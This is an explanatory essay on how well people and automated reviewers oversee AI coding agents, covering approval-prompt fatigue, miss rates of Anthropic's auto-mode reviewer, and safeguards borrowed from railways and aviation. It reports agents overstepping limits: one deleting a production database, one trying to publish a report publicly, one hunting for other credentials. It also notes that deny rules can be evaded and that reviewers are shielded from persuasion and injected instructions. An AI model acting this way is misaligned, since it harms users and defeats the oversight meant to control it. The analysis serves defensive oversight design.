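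Switching off prompts has contributed to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These reports don't show how often prompts prevent damage, since people rarely report deletions they refused.

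*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 76.6 per cent of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But fewer than half said they read requests carefully in general, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's testers also approved most of the risky commands that called for extra care, so people may overestimate how well they pick out the dangerous ones.

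Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70 against 43 per cent). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish what caused the gap, but it gives little support to the idea that knowing about past problems makes people review actions more closely.

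Adding more approval prompts could make an agent less safe. Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who loses some attention with each request, and finds that the safest policy sends only some of the agent's actions for approval. Turan tested this on a simulated reviewer, so whether the result holds in practice depends on how quickly real people tire.

### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

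Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when people let it run for longer. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). A company in this position could choose a test that favours its product, even if all the numbers it reports are accurate.

The testers might have refused more commands on a live system. They were not working on their own projects, and a dangerous command matters less when there is nothing valuable to destroy. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2 per cent of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The setting probably does not explain the whole gap between 14 and 89 per cent, but it could easily have affected the count of six extra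 catches.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used a model to grade the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

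This comparison is much weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's own account of its customers, quotes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, the manual sessions will contain the most dangerous work and could show more serious harm for that reason alone. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If those systems flagged auto mode sessions for smaller problems, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing.

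A reviewer could also score well in the experiment by blocking too much. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Applied to the earlier example of 10,000 actions with 10 dangerous ones, these rates would give about 40 needless blocks and 8 catches. The imagined human reviewer raised 500 false alarms to catch the same number. A needless block is also less disruptive than a false alarm from a person, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. But with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

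In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found the same weakness on a larger scale. The researchers gave Claude Code deliberately vague tasks, such as cleaning up old files without specifying which ones. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that went too far. Some were file edits that the reviewer never examined, but even among the overreaching actions it did examine, it missed 70 per cent. It also wrongly blocked 32 per cent of the legitimate actions. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because ordinary work contains fewer tasks like these.

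*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same vague tasks with a later version. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 actions that went too far (54 per cent) and wrongly blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones (37 per cent). The reviewers in two rival products, Codex and Qwen Code, missed 93 and 80 per cent of the actions that went too far. In most cases, the reviewer had no way to know the rule the agent was breaking, such as a rule that only the user's own files should be deleted. When the researchers added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code's reviewer missed only 8 per cent of the actions that went too far and wrongly blocked 2 per cent of the legitimate ones.

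Neither team tested people on these tasks, so we don't know whether people would have done better. But a user who asks for a clean-up usually knows whose files should go, while the reviewer can only infer it from the request. Anthropic's experiment left little room for this advantage, so the 89 per cent applies to commands that are plainly dangerous. A company should not expect the same rate when the danger depends on something only the user knows.

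Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the 1,053-tester experiment. The programmer Simon Willison, a frequent critic of coding agents' security, wrote in August 2026 that auto mode is clearly better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still misses 11 per cent. He wanted more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

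### Why plans may get more scrutiny

Anthropic has reported that people stop 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This advice makes sense only if people review a few important decisions more carefully than a long run of routine ones.

Anthropic's field data offer some support for this. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. People who approve almost every command often object when asked about the direction of the work. Users can also draw on knowledge that an automated reviewer may lack when they judge a plan, such as what the task was for and which parts of the system the agent should leave alone.

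Wu and colleagues similarly found that 65 per cent of the developers they surveyed had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what an agent has changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. People may check more carefully when they have something concrete to compare with what they wanted.

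But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention something, so a rejection doesn't always mean they caught an error. Anthropic's figures don't show how many accepted plans were dangerous. Agents also make decisions that are not in the plan. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database was trying to fix a problem, and a sensible plan for the repair might not have mentioned deleting anything.

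Careful review can fail too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on the tasks where they missed defects as on those where they found them. A company that asks reviewers to approve one plan instead of a hundred prompts will probably get more objections. To learn whether reviewers object to the right plans, it would have to plant dangerous plans among the real ones, as Anthropic did with commands.

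## Whether watchers can be made more reliable

People who defend human oversight can accept all this evidence and still blame the task. Someone who has to check hundreds of similar actions quickly will miss some of the dangerous ones, but might do much better if their company reorganised the work.

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), twelve people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. They often checked every answer in turn, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they worked out where the system tended to award too many points, or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors, but other researchers have tested several remedies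 directly.

### Training, warnings and a second person

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested several remedies at once. It used the simulated flight task from earlier research on automation bias, in which a computer aid sometimes failed but the gauges were always right. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The aid failed to report six events, each a chance for an omission error, and gave six wrong instructions, each a chance for a commission error.

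The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

Only the training about errors helped. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed after ordinary training. Ordering people to check made no reliable difference, and neither did the word "Verify". None of the measures reduced omission errors.

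This may be because a wrong instruction can remind people of their training, whereas silence does not. A permission prompt can do the same, but someone monitoring an agent that runs without prompts has to remember to check unaided. The students also used their training almost immediately, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends making training more concrete by showing overseers real cases in which the system failed. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) bases this advice on research that found direct experience of failures during training can reduce automation bias.

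Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's study. Pairs did no better than individuals, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*. Participants missed about 31 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event less than 10 per cent of the time. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, but both knew they were responsible for monitoring. Psychologists have found that people often make less effort when they share a task. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

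The pairs shared a display, and only one person could press the buttons. EDPS describes a stricter arrangement, a form of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people judge the same case without seeing each other's decisions. This should prevent one from following the other, though EDPS does not report how many more errors it catches. Two independent reviewers could still both miss a command that looks harmless to most people.

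### Holding people accountable

Reviewers might check more carefully if they expected to answer for their mistakes. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. They made more errors with an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time than with one that was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable. However, a good AI agent would give reviewers far fewer errors to catch than these aids did.

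In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried the same remedy on professional pilots of highly automated aircraft but found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so a company could not count on producing the same care by announcing that reviewers are responsible. Pilots also already answer for their flying, which may have left little accountability for the experimenters to add.

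What reviewers are held accountable for affects how carefully they check. EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian system that compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their performance targets rewarded volume. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want employers to drop such targets, reward careful review, and keep oversight away from anyone who benefits when the AI's output goes through. The last condition would exclude a programmer who approves an agent's commands to meet a deadline.

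### Deciding before the agent does

In Anthropic's trial with data analysts, the agent usually gave its view before the analyst had formed one. Mitchell and colleagues propose that users record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. This should reduce anchoring, and auditors can later compare users' initial and final decisions to see how often they change their minds.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea alongside other ways of making people stop and think. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing people its advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them.

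The analysts in Anthropic's trial often gave up their own view when the agent disagreed, so having one does not guarantee independence. Judging in advance also suits a single diagnosis better than several hundred commands, which nobody could judge one by one. A user could still write down, before the work begins, which files the agent may delete. That note would help the user review the agent's plan, but tests by Yang and colleagues suggest it might help an automated reviewer more.

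Explanations from the AI are a less promising remedy because they can make a mistake more convincing, though they can also help a reviewer find it. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received wrong recommendations with simple explanations.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airport screeners have much the same problem as people who review an agent's work, because almost every bag is harmless. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into their X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows them whether they caught each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends similar methods for overseeing automated decisions. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different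 task or more training.

The feedback matters because reviewers otherwise hear about their false alarms much sooner than their misses. Planted errors also make dangerous actions less rare. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, and a reviewer who had learned to object only about ten times caught 2.5 of them on average. Suppose the company plants 90 more, and the reviewer adjusts to object about 100 times, again matching the number of dangerous actions. On the same assumptions as before, the reviewer would catch about 4.7 of the ten real dangers without getting any better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. False alarms would rise from 7 or 8 to about 53.

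Planted test actions work only if they look like real ones. Reviewers who learn to recognise the planted ones could catch them all and still miss the real dangers. EDPS gives no figures for how many more real threats airport screeners catch, so the calculation shows how the remedy could work but doesn't measure its effect.

Planted errors also let a company measure its reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for other signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data in performance appraisals. Reviewers may also try to score well without paying more attention, for example by leaving a prompt open while answering email if their employer tracks reading time.

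### What an overseer needs

Even an alert reviewer can't catch an error if they can't tell what the agent has done. Passi and Singh set out four conditions (knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention) and find that companies put most effort into intervention and some into control. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving people a usable account of the agent's work.

Watchers have to check the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as the result. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer was close enough to pass the test. But the agent had used one fly to stand in for the whole group, and that fly happened to move at nearly the average speed. The researchers discovered this only when they reconstructed the agent's steps.

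Reconstructing an agent's work can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They want developers to highlight a few cues that reveal important mistakes instead of displaying everything. The laboratory's lead researcher had such a cue for a task about flies' legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But a cue like this helps mainly with errors its designer anticipated. The graph could still look plausible if the agent had placed every label one video frame too early or late.

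Control includes limiting the agent's tools and data and forbidding some actions. So that people can intervene in time, Passi and Singh want employers to specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its credentials or have it repeat a task, and to give those people enough time and training. Their fieldwork shows why these conditions matter, but not how many more errors people catch when a company meets them.

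The four conditions leave out motivation. EDPS uses a different list, from Sterz and colleagues, which requires overseers to have "fitting intentions" as well as information and power. In experiments it describes, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, which a better display would not have changed.

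Mitchell and colleagues concentrate on keeping overseers able to think critically. They propose that software pause before consequential actions and ask questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Programs would check whatever needs no judgement, and the agent would present its changes together after finishing a logical unit of work. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and split long watches into shifts. They would also have people regularly do the work without AI to keep the skills needed to judge the AI's output.

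The research on rest breaks and fading skills gives good reason to expect some of these proposals to help. But some of them are new, and Mitchell and colleagues do not measure how much they improve the oversight of agents.

### The European Union's bet on awareness

The EU's AI Act relies on people being able to oversee AI if they have the right information and skills. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

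The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission estimates that they will cover only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems. Many of those systems are in areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice. An agent that maintains a car rental company's database would probably not be covered.

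Skitka's experiment offers this approach some support, but the training that helped there involved more than telling people that the bias exists. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, worry that providers will treat the duty as requiring only that.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that awareness is only one influence on automation bias. System design, fatigue, workload and the working environment matter too. Deployers control many of these factors, yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the duties of providers. They argue that Article 14 should require measures that actually make the bias less likely, and that deployers should share the duty where they control the causes. They also warn that a provider could overcorrect by encouraging overseers to distrust the system, which might lead them to reject good decisions too.

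Enforcement would be difficult because one bad decision rarely proves that someone deferred to a machine. Often it isn't clear what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men. The rate for women is 75 per cent of the rate for men, which fails a common fairness test that requires at least 80 per cent, but an overseer might still judge the process fair. A court would probably have to rely on experts who examined the working conditions and records.

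EDPS also warns that an organisation may test a system less thoroughly, or delay fixing it, if it expects people to catch the system's mistakes. Requiring oversight could then make the system worse and leave its overseers with more errors to catch.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He proposed that government agencies should have to show experimentally that a form of human oversight works before relying on it.

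Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight scheme for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Testing is most expensive where errors are rare. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 dangerous actions in a test, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 67 and 89 per cent. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, it would take about 50,000 actions to produce 50 dangerous ones.

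A company could plant the 50 dangerous actions closer together, but reviewers would then be more likely to object, and the test would overstate how well they do in normal work. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting one command per session and hiring more than a thousand testers, but few companies that use agents could afford that. A developer could run the test once for all its customers, but the result wouldn't reflect each customer's staff and workload.

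Green's demand still seems reasonable. A company that can't find out how often its reviewers catch dangerous actions can keep them as an extra protection, but it has little basis for relying on them when it decides to let an agent act autonomously. The same demand should apply to automated reviewers, and it is easier to meet for them because a program can be tested on a thousand commands without fatigue.

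### Structures around attention

Urging people to be careful has a poor record. Most of the more promising remedies are set up in advance. A rota ends a reviewer's shift whether or not the reviewer feels tired, and planted errors expose lapses that the reviewer hasn't noticed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, audits and planted errors do not depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, so they remain useful even as that judgement gets worse.

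Someone who favours structural safeguards could argue that this concedes their point, because if vigilance needs a rota, a testing programme and protection from sales targets, the company is relying more on those arrangements than on anyone's attentiveness. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread across several people and organisations, and treat it as one layer of an AI system's safety infrastructure. On this view, it makes little sense to choose between people and structures, because human oversight is part of the structure.

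That is a good way to organise oversight, but it doesn't settle what will stop a particular command. A rota makes it more likely that a rested person will see the request to delete the customer database, but that person may still approve it. An audit might then reveal the weakness a week later, whereas an account without permission to delete would have prevented the loss.

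## How structural safeguards work without anyone paying attention

Engineers who protect factory workers from machines and chemicals also prefer safeguards that don't depend on anyone's attention. Their ranking of safeguards is called the hierarchy of controls.

### Why attentiveness comes last

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US public health agency, lists five ways to protect workers, starting with the most effective. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by changing a process so it no longer uses a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, leave the hazard in place but keep it away from people. Administrative controls change how people work, and personal protective equipment, such as a respirator, comes last.

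The order reflects how much effort each control requires from people once it is in place. If a factory has no solvent, workers can't inhale it, however tired they are. A respirator helps only if the worker wears it properly every time, and someone has to replace it when it wears out. CDC notes that the two lowest levels take continuing effort from workers and supervisors, and that employers often add them to processes whose hazards they have not controlled well. Eliminating a hazard is easiest while the process is still being designed.

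The ranking describes general effectiveness, so a particular control can do better or worse than its place suggests. A substitute, for example, may bring new risks. People also have a reason to remove a machine guard that slows their work, so CDC recommends engineering controls that don't interfere with the job and that users can't modify.

A permission prompt is an administrative control because it protects the database only if the user reads the prompt. Most of the remedies researchers have proposed for tired reviewers are also administrative controls. The CDC's examples of such controls include training, job rotation and rest breaks.

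Engineers developed this ranking for physical hazards, but unlike a solvent, an AI agent tries something else when it meets an obstacle. Anthropic describes how its agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another case, an agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching configuration files for other credentials. A company therefore has to consider what the agent might do after each refusal.

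### Seven safeguards for an agent

The table lists safeguards for the agent that might delete a customer database, following the same reasoning. Those near the top need the least judgement when the agent acts.

| Safeguard | What goes in | What decides | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld access | A command from the agent's account | The database's list of permissions | The agent gets an error |
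| Isolated environment | Each attempt to reach a file or website | The operating system, using a fixed list | The attempt fails |
| Reversible actions | A deletion | A storage rule that keeps the old data for a set time | Nothing is refused, but people can restore the data |
| Cap on number or size | An action and the running total | A counter | The action fails until the period ends or a person raises the cap |
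| Automated reviewer | The proposed action and the user's instructions | A second program or model | The agent looks for another way |
| Two approvals | A request for one irreversible action | Two people who judge it separately | The action does not run if either person refuses or fails to answer |
| Audit records | Every action and decision | An auditor, afterwards | Nothing is refused, but the company can correct the safeguards |

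Withholding access comes closest to elimination. A company can go further by having the agent work on a copy of the database filled with invented customers, which resembles substitution. It also matters where the company puts the limit. A permission in the database itself applies to the deletion, however the agent words the command. Claude Code users can write "deny rules", which block matching actions even when the user has switched off permission prompts, according to Anthropic's documentation. But a deny rule for shell commands matches the command as written, and in one configuration the agent can run commands in forms that the rules don't match.

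A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach while it runs. This helps when it is hard to tell from a command's wording what it will do, as with a request to run a setup script. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands have no network access by default. If a command needs a website, the agent requests access to that site, and an automated reviewer can approve it for that command only. Anthropic acknowledges that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. An agent also can't repair a live database from a sandbox that isn't connected to it.

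Reversibility lets an agent act and limits the damage afterwards. Claude Code's auto mode allows most edits to files in the project folder without review, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control, software that stores earlier versions of files. Version control protects only the changes that developers have saved to it, so before running a command that could discard changes that haven't been saved there, Claude Code checks for them and gives the result to the reviewer. Backups are also vulnerable if the agent can delete them, as one could at PocketOS. Some actions can't be undone from a backup at all, such as emailing the customer list to a stranger.

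A cap limits how much a company can lose before someone notices a mistake. If an agent can delete at most 20 customer records an hour and the company notices mistakes within two days, the company can lose at most 960 records. The cap must count records rather than commands, because a single command can delete all of them. Anthropic reports that its agent once tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small units of running software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer classified the commands as destructive and blocked them. A cap of ten pods would also have prevented most of the damage, without requiring any judgement, but it would have obstructed an engineer who wanted to shut down all 2,000.

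An automated reviewer can sometimes distinguish between those cases. Claude Code first applies the user's rules and lets the agent read files and make ordinary edits. The reviewer considers most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, it worked in two stages. A quick first check, told to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. The reviewer then reasoned at more length about the blocked actions and released most of them, which reduced needless blocks to 0.4 per cent. But it also released some dangerous actions, so the share of dangerous actions it missed rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

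After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with other work. Claude Code also blocks an action if the reviewer returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out. Railway engineers have long designed signals the same way, so that a fault leaves the signal in a safe condition.

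Requiring two approvals relies on people, but if the system withholds the necessary credential until both approvers have agreed, a request that nobody reads only causes a delay. The requirement still fails if both click "approve" without thinking, so a company should reserve it for actions that can't be undone and hide each approver's answer from the other.

Audit records can't stop the first mistake, but they can reveal a broad token or a missing delay before it contributes to a second one. The agent must not be able to alter these records. By default, Claude Code's reviewer blocks attempts to write to session transcripts. A company could make this a hard limit by sending the records to a separate system where the agent can add entries but not change them.

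### Whether an automated reviewer is a structure

An engineer can check a hard limit before the agent starts work. If the database rejects a deletion made with the agent's credentials, it will reject the next one made the same way, unless someone changes the permissions. The engineer still has to find and test any other routes to the data. Testing an automated reviewer only shows how often it catches dangerous commands, and a reviewer that stops nine in ten plainly dangerous ones may still miss the next.

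Anthropic's reviewer relies on judgment, so it needs protection from persuasion that a database's list of permissions does not. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the material the reviewer reads, because they might contain arguments that a deletion is safe or that the user has already agreed to it. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. When Anthropic included this material in tests, the reviewer became worse at handling actions that went beyond the user's request.

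The reviewer can also miss a user's instruction. If a user says not to deploy changes before a certain review, the reviewer looks for that instruction in the conversation each time it checks an action. But in a long session, Claude Code condenses older messages to save space, and the instruction may disappear. Anthropic's documentation recommends a deny rule to anyone who wants "a hard guarantee".

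Anthropic uses the name "hard denies" for kinds of action that the reviewer is designed never to approve, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. The user can override such a rule only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. These rules are still not hard limits, because a model has to recognise that a particular upload contains secrets, and it can get this wrong.

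An automated reviewer can make mistakes, so a company that uses one still seems to depend on vigilance for the verdicts. But ordinary software handles the steps around them without vigilance. It sends the actions to the reviewer, blocks those that receive no verdict and calls a person after repeated refusals, and engineers can test all of this in advance. In Nguyen's terms, the company could reasonably stop asking whether the review will take place, while continuing to ask how often the reviewer is right.

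Trusting an automated reviewer is therefore more like trusting a medical test than trusting a lock. A hospital can use a blood test that misses a known share of cases, as long as it doesn't treat every negative result as certain. Likewise, a company can let a reviewer decide whether to allow an action if an occasional mistake would be tolerable, but it needs a hard limit if an agent could destroy the only copy of the customer database.

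### Railways: from warnings to brakes

For decades, British railways relied on the Automatic Warning System, which sounds a horn in the cab as a train approaches a caution or stop signal. If the driver doesn't press a button to acknowledge the warning, the brakes come on. But once the driver has pressed the button, the system won't stop the train from passing a red signal.

On a busy line, drivers cancel many of these warnings while driving safely. *Automatic warning system alert limitations*, a finding by Australia's transport safety investigators, the ATSB, concerns a system of the same kind in Queensland that gave the same alarm for every restrictive signal, including a red one. The investigators concluded that drivers could become habituated to the alarm, which left the railway heavily dependent on procedures.

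On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit a high-speed train, killing 31 people. *Right Track 41*, from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, reports that the driver had cancelled three warnings before the collision. The cancellations are consistent with the idea that drivers cancel warnings by habit, but they don't show what this driver was thinking. The driver's response was only part of the problem. Wilson's *Taking control* reports that Lord Cullen's public inquiry raised issues with driver training, train protection and how the industry learned from experience.

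In 1994, British Rail decided not to equip the whole existing network with Automatic Train Protection, which supervises a train's speed continuously. *Signalling system evolution and historical context* gives cost as the reason. Engineers then developed a cheaper alternative, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which applies the brakes if a train passes an equipped signal at red or approaches it too fast. A minister told Parliament that the industry expected TPWS to deal with over 80 per cent of the risk that full protection could prevent (Hansard, 2002).

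After Ladbroke Grove, the industry sped up the work and finished it in 2003. According to the Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), it eventually fitted TPWS to about 13,000 signals, or 42 per cent of the network's total, concentrating on junctions and other places where trains could collide.

According to *Signals passed at danger*, from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, the risk from trains passing red signals fell by around 80 per cent between March 2001 and September 2006. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) accounts for only part of the fall, because the industry also withdrew older carriages and paid more attention to why drivers made mistakes.

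Train drivers still pass red signals. RSSB counted 306 cases in 2024/25, up from a low of 238 in the year to September 2012. Yet its measure of the risk stood at 52 per cent of the 2006 level. A few serious incidents can change that measure considerably. ORR explains that automatic braking reduces the danger when drivers pass a red signal but doesn't prevent them from passing it. These figures are the strongest evidence from the railways for structural safeguards, because the risk stayed low even as drivers passed red signals more often.

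TPWS still depended partly on people. In its early years, some drivers reset the system after it had stopped their train and carried on driving. The industry responded with changes to training and a clearer display for new trains. In estimating the remaining risk, it assumed that TPWS would fail 2 per cent of the times it was needed, including times when someone had wrongly switched it off.

The success of TPWS also weakened the case for a fuller system. The government had accepted TPWS as a temporary measure, which a later inquiry expected to last no more than ten years. But ORR (2021) concluded that TPWS had reduced the risk so much that the industry could no longer justify installing the fuller system for train protection alone. Similarly, a company could struggle to justify hard limits if a cheap automated reviewer prevents most of the accidents that would have led it to pay for them.

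A safe response to a fault can depend on other protections, as a fatal train collision near Bedford on 19 June 2026 shows. Railnews (2026) reports that a fault in one train's Automatic Warning System made its brakes come on, and that a second train passed the red signal behind it. White's *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* says the second train's driver died and more than 160 passengers were hurt. Investigators are still examining why that train passed the signal, so we can't yet judge from the accident how well automatic braking works. But stopping the first train was safe only if the next one stopped too. Similarly, an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable unless the company has planned for the interruption.

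### Überlingen: deciding in advance whom to follow

Aviation instead left the pilot in control. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision avoidance devices on board issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed its device, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

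The aircraft's collision-avoidance devices exchanged signals and told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the controller could not see this advice. The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the devices or both had followed the controller, but each crew followed a different one. German investigators found that the international rules for pilots were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization then stated explicitly that pilots must follow the device even if a controller tells them otherwise. Engineers also improved the device's ability to reverse its advice when one of the aircraft doesn't comply.

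The rule is an administrative control, since a pilot still has to obey it. It requires pilots to follow a machine even when a person contradicts it. This might resemble automation bias, but aviation authorities made the choice in advance, for one narrow situation in which the device has more current information than the controller. The crew no longer has to decide whom to believe with less than a minute left. This is a good reason to settle conflicts between safeguards beforehand, but it doesn't show that people should defer to machines in general.

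Companies that use agents face a similar conflict when a reviewer blocks an action the user wants. Claude Code gives the user the final say in some cases, but only if the user names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, telling the agent it "can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a project's code) is not enough unless the user also names the branch. The approval normally covers one action. For some other actions, the user has to leave auto mode and answer a permission prompt.

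### What carries over to AI agents

The transport cases suggest three advantages of structural safeguards. Engineers can test the brakes at a signal before any passengers depend on them. The equipment responds to the thousandth red signal as it did to the first. Finally, the lesson of Ladbroke Grove is built into thousands of signals, so the railway keeps it even as the drivers who remember the crash retire.

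Hard limits on AI agents have all three advantages as long as nobody changes the configuration. If a company discovers after an accident that its agent could delete backups, it can withdraw that permission, and the limit will apply to every later version of the agent. The hardest part is finding all the routes to test, since an agent may try one that no engineer thought of.

An automated reviewer has these advantages only in part. Companies can test it beforehand, but a good result on obvious dangers is weak evidence of how it will handle vague requests, as the independent tests of Claude Code showed. It doesn't tire, but its verdict depends on the conversation, so it may allow a command in one session and block the same command in another. The model behind it can also change. Anthropic's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the company published its figures in March 2026 and now runs on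 Sonnet 5 by default, so a company relying on those figures would be relying on tests of a different model.

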